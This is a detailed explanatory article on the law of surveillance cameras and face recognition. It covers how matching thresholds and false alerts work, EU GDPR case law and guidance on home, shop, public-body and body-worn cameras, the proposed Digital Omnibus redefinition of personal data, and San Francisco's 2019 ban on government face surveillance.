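# Surveillance cameras under the GDPR and under city bans on face recognition

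## Cameras, face recognition and the two kinds of law

Shops, transport operators, councils and police forces film public places to deter theft, watch over crowds and gather evidence after a crime. An ordinary surveillance camera only records a scene, which somebody may watch live or replay later. Face recognition software compares the faces in such pictures with stored photographs to find out who a person is. In the European Union, the main law on both is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has applied to almost anyone who handles information about identifiable people, and so to almost anyone who films them. In the United States, some cities have instead banned their own departments from using face recognition, beginning in 2019 with San Francisco and Somerville, a small city next to Boston.

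The GDPR regulates the handling of personal data, while the American city bans regulate the use of face recognition. Whether each law covers a camera system depends on what the system does between capturing an image and sending an alert.

### From image to alert

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a survey by the US National Academies, divides a face recognition program into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds a face in the picture, cuts it out, straightens it and shrinks it to a small square, often only 112 pixels to a side, in which pores and single hairs no longer show. The feature extractor, a neural network, turns the square into a string of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on large collections of labelled photographs until pictures of the same person yield similar templates despite changes of light, pose and age, while pictures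 of different people yield dissimilar ones. The comparator measures how close two templates are and outputs a single number, the similarity score.

People easily misread this score, which is not a probability and follows no standard. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100, and at least one goes up to 19,000. A low score is also ambiguous, because a blurred photograph of the right person can score as low as a sharp photograph of the wrong one. The system's owner therefore sets a threshold, often on the vendor's advice, that a score must reach to count as a match.

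Face recognition on the street uses a watchlist, a set of people the operator wants to find. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the professional guidance for police in England and Wales, describes the steps. The software computes a template for each face in the video and compares it with the templates on the watchlist, and a score above the threshold sets off an alert. This works only inside a "zone of recognition", the part of the camera's view where faces appear large and sharp enough. After an alert, an officer looks at the two pictures side by side, a step the College calls adjudication, and decides whether to approach the person.

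The National Academies note that an attacker can, with some difficulty, turn a face template back into something that resembles the original face, and that a template can also reveal facts such as the person's sex. Whoever stores templates therefore has to guard them much as they would guard the photographs.

### Finding a face, checking it, searching for it, sorting it

"Facial recognition" loosely refers to several tasks. Detection establishes only that a picture contains a face, which is enough for a program that blurs faces before publication. Verification compares one face with one stored template to check a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or a passport gate opens. Identification compares the face of someone who has not claimed an identity with many templates. Categorisation estimates a trait such as sex or age without identifying the person.

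Mixing up these tasks has confused the public debate. *Gender Shades*, a well-known 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial programs classified up to 35% of African women as men. As the National Academies point out, those programs sorted faces by sex and could not have recognised anyone, so the figure is not an error rate for face recognition. But recognition software also has uneven error rates.

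Identification can happen live or afterwards. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, a test for two British police forces, also describes a form in between, in which an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches the picture at once. Live recognition raises an alert only when a match score reaches the threshold, and the great majority of passers-by set off no alert. In a retrospective search, an investigator submits a still of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's recording. The software applies no threshold and returns a ranked list of the most similar faces in a database, even if the person is not in it. Any existing recording can be used, even if the camera was not bought for face recognition.

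A ranked list leaves the decision to whoever reads it. Human review is a real safeguard, but reviewers also make mistakes. The National Academies calculate that a reviewer who wrongly accepts only 1 pair in 100 has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of accepting at least one of 50 wrong candidates. An error rate of 1% is not a pessimistic guess. In one experiment they report, forensic face examiners had three months to judge 20 pairs of decent photographs, and only 7 of the 57 got every pair right.

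### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose that 50,000 people walk past a live face recognition system in a day and that 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software recognises 90% of listed people and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, a false-alert rate of 0.1%. Both rates are plausible. The College of Policing uses them to illustrate its definitions, and its *Key performance metrics* (2022) gives 0.1% as the most that a force should accept in most situations.

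Of the 10 listed people, 9 set off an alert and one walks by unnoticed. Of the other 49,990, about 50 set off an alert as well. The officers receive some 59 alerts, of which 9 are right:

9 ÷ (9 + 50) ≈ 15%

So a system that does not flag 99.9% of innocent passers-by can still be wrong in about 85% of its alerts. The false-alert rate is a share of everyone who passes, but an officer who receives an alert wants to know what share of alerts are right, which depends heavily on how rare wanted people are in the crowd. If 100 of the 50,000 people were listed, the same software would give 90 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so 64% would be right. If none were listed, every alert would be wrong, however good the software was.

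British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces in a pilot at busy London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a notice from Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance. The rate of false alerts per face scanned was very low, even though the only alert was wrong.

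Actual false-alert rates can evidently fall far below the 0.1% of the example. *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, published by London's Metropolitan Police, reports 12 false alerts in a year in which more than three million faces passed the force's cameras. At that rate, the crowd of 50,000 would produce about one false alert every five days. Such counts cannot show how many wanted people the system missed, because nobody knows who passed undetected. To measure that, testers have to send known people through the crowd. Mansfield did so at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, with about 400 volunteers, mostly actors and extras along with a group of police cadets, and afterwards replayed the video against a watchlist that contained their faces.

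The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) later tested another product on the same footage, and its results show the effect of changing the threshold. The second and third columns below come from that report and assume a watchlist of 18,000 images. The last three columns apply those rates to the crowd of 50,000 that includes 10 people on the watchlist.

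| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alerts among others | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 9.4 | 60 | 13% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 9.2 | 26 | 26% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 8.9 | 9 | 50% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 78% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people. Going from 45 to 60 removes all but two or three of the 60 false alerts while losing, on average, less than one of the ten wanted people. The figures in the bottom rows are rough because they rest on only seven false alerts at threshold 55 and two at 60. At 63 the laboratory recorded no false alerts, and recognition fell to 83.1%.

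An operator setting the match threshold has to judge whether missed matches or false alarms are worse. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains why the force chose a threshold of 55. Its scientific adviser saw no case for going higher, because the system would then miss offenders who threaten the public. Lowering the threshold to 51 would have raised recognition by 1.7 percentage points, which the adviser thought was not necessarily worth the extra false alarms. The National Physical Laboratory estimates that a watchlist one tenth as long also produces about one tenth as many false alerts and leaves recognition almost unchanged. An operator therefore controls much of the risk by choosing whom to list, where to set the threshold and how many people to scan, and these choices have little to do with the quality of the algorithm.

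### A law about data and a law about a tool

European law regulates those choices and the people who make them. The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers personal data, meaning information relating to a person who is identified or can be identified. A recognisable image of someone counts as personal data, even if nobody watching knows the person's name. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. If a supermarket puts up cameras against theft and hires a firm to store and analyse the footage on its instructions, the supermarket is the controller and the firm is the processor. Each member state must have at least one supervisory authority, an independent public body that hears complaints, investigates and can impose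 fines. These authorities meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which publishes common guidance.

The GDPR applies to public and private bodies but not to purely personal or household activity. It requires a camera operator to have a purpose, a legal ground and safeguards. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020), the controller should write down a specific purpose for every camera, and "for your safety" is too vague. The legal ground will usually be a public task or a legitimate interest that the rights of the people filmed do not outweigh. The controller must also consider whether a fence, better lighting or a guard would serve the purpose with less intrusion. Safeguards include warning signs and limits on how long footage is kept. Stricter conditions apply when software processes faces to single people out, because this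 produces biometric data. The GDPR does not forbid cameras as such, so a controller who can justify the filming and meets these conditions may film.

Police work mostly falls outside the GDPR. When police and similar authorities process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead. The GDPR is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive sets a result that each state has to reach through its own laws, and the details vary by country. A supermarket that searches for known shoplifters is therefore under the GDPR, while a detective who searches for a robbery suspect is under the national law that implements the directive. The EDPB (2023) has said that police may use face recognition only in strict compliance with the directive, and only where it is necessary and proportionate.

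In 2019 the United States, by contrast, had no general federal privacy law. Congress had passed laws for particular fields, including health records, credit reports and data collected online from children. But no federal statute set general conditions for a city that wanted to search the faces on its streets, and residents had no national authority to complain to about it. City councils' power over private business depends on state law, but they control what their own departments buy and do, so they could pass rules for those departments quickly and on their own.

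In May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, passed an ordinance (a city or county law) prohibiting government use of face surveillance. It was the first such ban by a city in the country, according to *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, an announcement from the ACLU of Northern California, a civil-liberties group that campaigned for it. Supporters called face surveillance "incompatible with a healthy democracy" and argued that government use would worsen discriminatory policing, discourage people from taking part in civic life and expose immigrants to the federal deportation authorities. A lower false-alert rate answers none of these objections, since a system that never made a mistake would be better at following people. For someone who holds that view, conditions on use would not solve the problem, and a ban is the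 natural remedy. The ordinance put other surveillance technology under public oversight instead of banning it.

The GDPR and city bans on face recognition treat some ordinary cases differently. If a department store in Lyon wants to match its customers against a list of known thieves, it needs a legal ground sufficient for processing biometric data, and the supervisory authority may decide that it has none. San Francisco's ban would not stop a store there from doing the same, because it binds only city departments. The ban would stop the city's parks department from running a vandal's face through a database, however serious the damage or accurate the software. A European authority assessing the same search by a parks department would have to consider its purpose, whether it was necessary, and the law under which the department was acting.

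## When the GDPR covers a camera and what makes the filming lawful

A European authority has to establish that the GDPR applies to a camera before it can judge the camera's purpose. The GDPR does not cover cameras that show no identifiable people, cameras that serve only a private household, or filming by the police, who follow separate rules. Everyone else who films needs a legal ground under Article 6.

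### Whether anyone is identifiable

The EDPB points out that the GDPR does not cover dummy cameras because they collect no personal data, though some member states restrict them under other laws. The GDPR also does not cover a car's parking camera if it picks up no number plates or recognisable passers-by. It covers footage from a high altitude only when someone could link the footage to a specific person.

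A camera at a shop door or on a street corner nearly always produces personal data. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling them out. A shopkeeper who doesn't know a thief can give the recording to the police, who may well identify the thief. In a 2014 case about a camera on a family home, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a recorded image of a person is personal data because it makes identification possible (CJEU, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording*, 2014).

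### Home cameras that film the street

František Ryneš, a Czech householder, put up a camera after unknown attackers had troubled his family for several years and repeatedly broken the windows. Woods (2014), in *Bringing data protection home*, describes the camera as fixed under the eaves, unable to turn, and aimed at the entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. It recorded to a hard drive, and new recordings overwrote old ones. One night in October 2007 someone broke a window with a catapult, and the footage led the police to two suspects. One of them challenged the filming before the Czech data-protection office, which fined Ryneš, partly because he had recorded the suspect on a public footpath without consent.

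European data-protection law exempts what a private individual does in the course of a "purely personal or household activity", now under Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR. A Czech court asked the CJEU whether this exemption covered Ryneš. The CJEU read it narrowly and held that it does not apply to a camera that records a public space, because such a camera points outwards from the private sphere. The law therefore applied to Ryneš, but this did not make his camera unlawful. The CJEU pointed out that a householder has a legitimate interest in protecting family and property, which can justify filming without consent.

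The judgment interpreted the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association of technology companies, argued in its *Response to EDPB consultation on video devices* (2019) that the GDPR widened the exemption. It relied on Recital 18, which describes exempt activity as having no connection to professional or commercial activity and mentions social networking. The EDPB kept the narrow reading. Under its current summary, *Video devices & data protection* (2026), the GDPR covers a home camera that constantly records the street or a neighbour's property.

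Much private filming remains exempt. The EDPB gives the examples of a tourist who shows holiday videos to friends and a family that films its own fenced garden. For cameras inside a home, the EDPB considers the whole situation, including whether the user knows the people on film, whether the scale suggests professional activity and how badly the filming could affect them. Companies, clubs and residents' associations cannot use the exemption, since it covers only natural persons.

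### When the police rules apply instead

The Law Enforcement Directive covers only the police and similar authorities, so a shopkeeper who films to catch thieves stays under the GDPR. But both laws can apply to the same recording at different stages. Suppose a shop's camera records someone stealing a customer's wallet. If the police ask for the footage and national law obliges the shop to cooperate, the shop's ground under the GDPR for handing it over is legal obligation. If the owner sends it unasked, the ground is usually legitimate interest, and the EDPB expects a reasonable suspicion that someone has committed a crime. The directive covers what the police then do with the recording.

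### Legitimate interest: the test for private operators

Article 6 lists six legal grounds: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, vital interests, a public task and legitimate interests. Some operators film because national law obliges them to. Most private operators rely on legitimate interests. The leading case on how that ground applies to cameras is the CJEU's *TK v Asociația de Proprietari bloc M5A-ScaraA* (2019), about an apartment building in Bucharest.

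In 2016 the association of flat owners there installed three cameras, which covered the front of the building, the ground-floor hallway and the lift. Vandals had damaged the lift many times and thieves had broken into several flats, even though the association had already fitted an intercom and a magnetic-card entry system. One owner, TK, asked a court to order the cameras' removal, arguing that they breached his right to private life. The 1995 directive applied to the case, but the GDPR has kept the structure of the test. To rely on this ground, the operator must pursue a legitimate interest, the filming must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people on film must not outweigh it.

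Protecting property, health and life counts as a legitimate interest. The Romanian court asked whether the operator had to prove the danger. The CJEU answered that the interest must be "present and effective" at the time of filming, not hypothetical, but that the operator does not necessarily need to have suffered an incident already.

In guidelines adopted seven weeks later, the EDPB sounds stricter. It asks for a "real-life situation of distress", such as past damage or serious incidents, before surveillance starts. DIGITALEUROPE had objected to that phrase in the draft, arguing that any owner has an interest in protecting property, whether or not a crime has occurred or is likely. The EDPB kept the phrase, but its examples make the requirement easier to meet. A jeweller or a petrol station can point to the danger typical of its trade. Someone opening a new shop can rely on vandalism at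 neighbouring shops, though not on national crime figures alone. The guidelines therefore differ little from the judgment in practice, and where they do, national courts have to follow the CJEU. A cautious operator will still keep the record the EDPB recommends, with the date, manner and financial loss of each incident, and will check periodically whether the danger persists.

**Necessity.** The operator has to ask whether a less intrusive measure could reasonably protect the property as effectively. Besides the fences, lighting and guards mentioned earlier, the EDPB lists security locks, tamper-proof windows and anti-graffiti coating. In Bucharest the card system had already proved insufficient, which counted in the association's favour. The CJEU also applied the necessity test to how a camera operates. The operator must consider whether filming only at night or outside working hours would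 be enough, and must block or obscure parts of the picture showing places it does not need to watch.

The EDPB considers that the need to film generally ends at the property boundary. A bookshop worried about vandalism should film its own premises but not the street. The EDPB accepts that protection may in individual cases require filming the immediate surroundings. DIGITALEUROPE wanted a looser standard, under which a camera would be necessary if it made protection more effective. That standard is hard to reconcile with the judgment in *TK*, which accepts limits on data protection only so far as they are "strictly necessary".

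Even a necessary camera is unlawful if its intrusion on the people filmed outweighs the operator's interest in filming. The CJEU considers how sensitive the data are, how many people have access to them and by what means, and whether the people filmed could reasonably expect the processing. The EDPB also considers the size of the area and the number of people in it, so a camera on a remote radio mast intrudes less than one in a pedestrian zone. A restaurant clearly may not film its toilets to check that they are tidy. A car park with repeated thefts may film during the hours when they happen, because drivers stay only briefly, do not come there to relax and benefit from the protection themselves.

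People's expectations are the weakest part of this test. The EDPB holds that people expect to be free of cameras where they rest or linger, as on park benches and at restaurant tables, while a bank's customers expect to find one. DIGITALEUROPE replied that a bank customer in the 1960s might not have expected one. The objection has some force, because a standard based on what people expect will protect them less as cameras multiply. The EDPB does stop operators from defeating the expectation of privacy just by announcing the camera, since it asks what an objective outsider would expect and gives no weight to warning signs.

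The CJEU left the final decision on the Bucharest cameras to the Romanian court, though it said the association seemed to have taken proportionality into account. It also repeated that member states may not fix the outcome of the balancing in advance for whole categories of data. Each operator therefore has to do the balancing for its own cameras, and the EDPB does not consider it enough to compare them with a similar case.

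### Public task: the test for public bodies

A town council cannot rely on legitimate interest as the legal ground for its official work. Article 6 rules this out for public authorities carrying out their tasks, because the legislature, not the authority, should decide when the state may use people's data. The council needs the public task ground in Article 6(1)(e) instead. Article 6(3) requires the task to have a basis in EU or national law, and that law must serve an aim in the public interest and be proportionate to that aim.

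A council that wants cameras to make a square safer must find the law that gives it the task of keeping order there, or of protecting a public building, and show that the task requires cameras. The GDPR does not require a separate statute for every camera, but it lets member states write more detailed rules on video surveillance, so the same camera on the same kind of square can be lawful in one country and lack a legal basis in another. Where a body's official powers do not cover filming, the EDPB sees limited scope for it under other legislation, such as health and safety rules that protect visitors and staff.

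### Why consent rarely works in a street

Consent under the GDPR must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. The controller must be able to prove it, and people must be able to withdraw it. A street camera films an unknown number of people before anyone could ask for their consent. If one of them later withdrew consent, the controller would have to stop filming that person while still filming everybody else, and would find it hard to prove that it had stopped.

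In the EDPB's view, entering an area marked by a sign is not by itself the clear affirmative act that consent requires, and someone who has to use the pavement to get home has no free choice anyway. Employers have a similar difficulty, because staff can seldom refuse without worrying about the consequences. Consent works best when a few people ask to be filmed, such as an athlete who wants to study a technique. If the club decides to film the whole team, some players may agree only to avoid letting the others down.

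### A shop with repeated break-ins

Suppose thieves have broken into a bicycle shop four times in a year, each time at night by smashing the window from the pavement. Stronger locks and an alarm did not stop them. The owner now mounts a camera that records around the clock and covers the door, the window and the full width of the pavement. About 2,000 people walk past each day, 60 of them between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m.

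The GDPR applies because the faces are recognisable and the shop is neither a household nor a police force. Four documented burglaries establish a real and present interest. Filming the door and window at night is probably necessary too, because the owner has tried other measures and needs a recording to identify the thieves. Filming the pavement in the daytime is harder to justify, because nobody has broken in by day and 1,940 of the 2,000 passers-by appear on film during those hours.

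If the camera runs only from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., it films 97% fewer passers-by, and the shop loses only footage that the burglaries could not justify recording. If the owner also has a problem with shoplifters during the day, dealing with them is a separate purpose that needs its own justification. A camera inside the shop would serve that purpose without filming the street.

The owner can end the view at the shopfront by tilting the camera or masking part of the picture, which is the usual answer in the EDPB's bookshop example. This owner can argue for keeping a narrow strip of pavement in view, because the thieves stand there when they break the glass, and a view confined to the shop might show little more than an arm. That argument does not justify filming as far as the opposite kerb. If the picture also included a café's tables in the evening, it would show people where they expect to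 be left alone, and the owner would probably lose when their interests were weighed against his or her own.

The owner could let the system record, delete the footage automatically after a short time and view it only after a break-in. Although a live picture on the owner's phone leaves no archive, the EDPB notes that constant watching can intrude more than a recording nobody views. A live picture also provides no evidence afterwards. Live monitoring without recording might be the better choice if a guard stood ready to intervene during a burglary.

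Who runs the camera also matters. If the owner lived above the shop and ran the camera as a private resident, the GDPR would still apply under *Ryneš* because the camera films the pavement. If the town put the same camera on a lamp post as part of its official work, it could not rely on legitimate interest, despite the four burglaries, and would have to name the law its task is based on.

### Data that are personal for one holder and not for another

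Suppose the shop blurs every face, keeps the original video, and sends the blurred copy to a company that counts passers-by. Whether the company holds personal data depends on whether the shop's ability to identify people matters, or only the company's. EU institutions have opposed each other in court over this question.

The dispute began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte after pseudonymising them, which means replacing names with codes. Only the SRB could link the codes to the people, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. Several of the people complained that the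 SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023.

On appeal, the EDPS (2025) argued that the comments were personal data because the SRB had the table linking codes and names, even if Deloitte could not possibly access it. The EDPB intervened in support of the EDPS, and the European Commission in support of the SRB, according to the official notice of the judgment, the CJEU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025).

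Each side won part of the argument. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), pseudonymised data are not personal "in all cases and for every person". If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data are not personal for that recipient. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) quotes the court's reasoning that the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" would have no practical effect if such data were always personal for everybody. But the duty to inform people arises when the controller collects their data, and the SRB knew who they were at that point. It therefore had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The CJEU set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back.

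The case concerned written comments and a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. Its reasoning leads to different results for the bicycle shop and the counting company. The blurred copy remains personal data for the shop, which can use the time on the recording to match it with the original. Even if the shop kept no original, its system would have to capture recognisable faces before blurring them, and that step needs a legal ground. The counting company may be outside the GDPR, but only if it has no means reasonably likely to identify anyone. Blurring faces does not guarantee this, because clothing, a way of walking or a regular arrival at nine each morning can single a person out, and the company might also be able to obtain the original or reverse a weak blur. Even if the company is outside the GDPR, the shop has to tell people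 who receives the footage.

### The proposed new definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a holder-by-holder test for personal data into the GDPR itself, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to *EDPB EDPS publish opinion on Digital Omnibus proposal*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, information would not be personal data for an entity that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal data for that entity just because a later recipient could identify the person. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission set criteria for identifiability in implementing acts, which are detailed rules it can adopt without a new law.

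The counting company would have gained from this, because the blurred video would not have been personal data in its own hands even if it had passed the video to a business able to recognise the people in it. The shop would have gained much less, because even if it cannot name the strangers in its original footage, it can take the footage to the police, as Ryneš did.

In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS "strongly" urged lawmakers to reject the proposed definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* announcement says the proposal goes beyond the CJEU's case law and would significantly narrow the concept. The two bodies also opposed the implementing acts, which would let the Commission decide how far data-protection law reaches. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes them as saying that a definition "should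 say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

Supporters of the change blame the present law for the uncertainty. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the German law firm Noerr, argues that liability should depend on what a controller can actually do, and that abstract risks of re-identification hold back data projects. This complaint is reasonable for a company that receives coded or blurred data and has to guess what others might do with them. But the *SRB* judgment already addresses part of it, without excusing a recipient who passes the data on.

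The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, sided with the authorities on the definition. It agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). An earlier Council working paper set out this approach in a new Article 29a, which would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text and have the EDPB issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the June draft for mentioning the capabilities of the individual holder only in a recital, which does not bind as an article does.

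Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can start only after that. In its *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb has counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament to the parts on the GDPR and online privacy. Until the institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, the current definition applies, and a company that receives blurred footage has to work out from the *SRB* judgment whether the GDPR covers the footage.

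## What the operator of a camera must do

An operator with a legal ground for filming also has duties, which last from planning the system to deleting the last recording. Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop with four night burglaries has decided to film the door, the window and a narrow strip of pavement between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m.

### Before the camera goes up

The owner first writes down the camera's purpose. The EDPB's guidelines allow one document to cover several cameras with the same purpose. In its plain-language summary, the EDPB calls even "property protection" too vague and prefers "preventing theft in the warehouse". The bicycle shop might write "identifying people who break in at night". The wording later determines how much of the street the camera may show, how long the owner may keep the footage and whether the owner can refuse a request to delete it.

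Article 25 requires the controller to build such limits into the system from the start. The owner should buy equipment that can mask irrelevant parts of the picture and switch off functions that are unnecessary for the camera's purpose, such as zoom or sound recording. A microphone over the door would pick up conversations on the pavement but do little to help identify a burglar.

The controller must also list video surveillance in its register of processing under Article 30, according to Luxembourg's supervisory authority, the CNPD. Failure to do this was one reason a hidden camera system at the Samaritaine, a Paris department store, was unlawful. In August 2023, after a rise in thefts, the store installed cameras disguised as smoke detectors in two storerooms. Employees discovered them, and the store removed them the next month. France's authority, the CNIL, fined the store €100,000 in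 September 2025. According to the CNIL's *Hidden cameras* (2025), an employer may hide cameras for a short time in exceptional circumstances, but only after a documented analysis. The store had done no such analysis, had left the cameras out of its register and its impact assessment, and had told its data protection officer, the adviser who monitors compliance, only several weeks after installing them. The cameras also recorded sound, which the CNIL found excessive.

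Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Article 35(3)(c) names one such case, the systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area on a large scale. Under Article 35(7) the document must contain at least:

1. a systematic description of the planned filming and its purposes, including the legitimate interest if the controller relies on one;
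2. an assessment of whether the filming is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
3. an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people filmed;
4. the measures planned against those risks, including safeguards and security.

For a town-centre system, the description would cover where each camera is placed, when it films, who watches and how long the footage is kept. The risks might include an employee who follows someone out of curiosity, or a leak that reveals who visited a clinic. The measures would include masking windows in the picture, logging access and deleting footage automatically. The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and seek the views of the people affected where appropriate.

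If a high risk would remain despite the measures, the controller has to consult the supervisory authority before starting the processing. This seldom happens in Austria, where the authority, the DSB, received one such consultation in 2023, one in 2024 and none in 2025, across all kinds of processing. These figures don't show whether controllers almost always reduce the risk enough or rarely consult the authority when they haven't.

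The GDPR does not define "large scale". Authorities consider the number of people, the amount of data, the duration and the area, and each publishes a national list of processing that always needs an assessment. The EDPB expects that many camera systems will need one. The bicycle shop's single camera, which films 60 passers-by a night, seems far from large scale, but the owner should still check the national list. The need for an assessment is clearer for a large retailer beside a railway station. The German technology news site heise reports in *PIN keypad filmed* that IKEA switched on the cameras at its new store next to Vienna's Westbahnhof before its assessment was ready.

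### The sign and the full notice

People have a right to know that a camera is filming them, but Article 13 requires operators to give more information than fits on a sign. The EDPB therefore accepts a notice in two layers. The first is a warning sign at about eye level, which people can read before they enter the filmed area. The sign must let people work out which area the camera covers, so that they can avoid it or adapt their behaviour, but it need not show where the camera is.

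The sign should give the purpose, the identity of the controller, the rights of the people filmed, whatever affects them most, and directions to the full notice. For the bicycle shop it could read:

> Station Road Cycles (telephone, e-mail) films this shopfront from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. to identify burglars. We delete recordings after 72 hours. You can ask us for access to your data or ask us to erase it. Full information is available at the till and on our website.

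The sign should also mention anything that might surprise people, such as the transfer of footage to a company outside the EU. The EDPB says that if the sign mentions neither storage nor transfer, people should be able to trust that the footage is only being watched live.

The second layer contains everything that Article 13 requires, including the legal basis, the recipients of the footage and the right to complain to a supervisory authority. A sheet at the till or a poster will do. People should be able to read it without entering the filmed area. A QR code alone is not enough, because the information should also be available offline. The bicycle shop's camera runs only when the till is closed, so people who walk past at night cannot read a sheet kept there. A telephone number and a web address on the sign help them get the information.

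A dispute over ticket inspectors in Stockholm tested whether Article 13 applies to people who have only been filmed. The transport company Storstockholms Lokaltrafik (SL) had given its inspectors body cameras that recorded picture and sound throughout their shifts. The cameras overwrote footage after one minute unless the inspector saved it, which SL told inspectors to do when they issued a fine or faced a threat (A&O Shearman, *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information*, 2026). Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, fined SL 16 million kronor in June 2021, including 4 million for giving passengers too little information (IMY, 2021).

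SL replied that Article 14 applied instead of Article 13 because it had collected the data indirectly. The two articles differ mainly in when the controller must inform people. Article 13 requires this when the controller collects data from them, while Article 14, which covers data from another source, generally allows up to a month and has wider exceptions. *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport* (Pingen, 2026) reports that a Swedish appeal court annulled the fine because it found that Article 13 did not apply.

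The CJEU disagreed on 18 December 2025, holding that Article 13, not Article 14, governs the information owed to people filmed by the inspectors' cameras (*Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik*, 2026). Which article applies depends on where the data come from, and someone who observes a person collects data directly from that person, even if the person does nothing and notices nothing. If Article 14 applied, Pingen explains, controllers could film people without telling them at the time, which would make hidden surveillance easier. The court's press release, *GDPR* (2025), confirms that a controller may put the most important information on a warning sign and the rest in an easily accessible place. The case then returned to the Swedish Supreme Administrative Court for a decision on SL. The reasoning also applies to a camera on a wall, which is how the EDPB had read Article 13 since its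 2020 guidelines.

### How long to keep the footage

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for footage. The controller may keep it for as long as the purpose requires, but must be able to justify the period. Because people usually notice damage within one or two days, the EDPB concludes that most controllers should delete footage after a few days, ideally automatically. The longer the period, "especially when beyond 72 hours", the more justification the controller needs.

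Operators need stronger reasons to keep footage for more than 72 hours, but even a shorter period can be too long. For a small shop whose owner would notice vandalism the same day, the EDPB considers 24 hours sufficient, with more time for weekends and holidays. If the bicycle shop closes at 6 p.m. on Saturday and reopens at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, nobody checks the window for 63 hours, so deleting footage after 72 hours is easy to defend. After a burglary, the owner can save the relevant minutes for the police or a court case and let the system delete the rest.

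Some countries set their own retention limits. Spain's data-protection act of 2018 requires operators to delete security footage within a month unless they need it as evidence of certain offences. Poland's Labour Code generally allows employers to keep footage for up to three months. These are maximum periods, so a Spanish shop that needs its recordings for only two days should not keep them for a month. National law can also conflict with the GDPR. In the IKEA case, an Austrian court refused for this reason to apply two sections of the national data-protection act that seemed to permit video surveillance in many situations. The law journal Datenschutz konkret (2026) reports a ruling by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court that the lawfulness of private video surveillance must follow from the GDPR.

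### Requests from people in the picture

Anyone who appears in a stored recording can ask for a copy under Article 15. The controller normally has one month to answer and may not charge for the first copy. It must first find the person in the footage, and it may not know what they look like. In the EDPB's example of a shopping mall with 30,000 visitors a day, the visitor is expected to say when they came, to within about an hour. If the mall is open for 12 hours, that reduces the search from 30,000 people to about 2,500.

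Other people will often be in the same picture. The controller should blur them and hand over the rest, and may not use their privacy as an excuse to reject a legitimate request. If it cannot find the person who made the request, it should say so and specify which area and cameras were involved.

Short storage periods make many requests for footage pointless. If the system deletes everything after two days and a request arrives on the third, the operator need only reply that the footage no longer exists. If the request arrives on the first day, the operator should set the recording aside at once, because the system would otherwise delete it long before the one-month deadline for an answer.

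A controller may refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, or charge a reasonable fee, but it must prove that the request meets that standard. Datenschutz konkret reports that even a first request can be excessive. That gives operators some protection against people who ask only to cause trouble.

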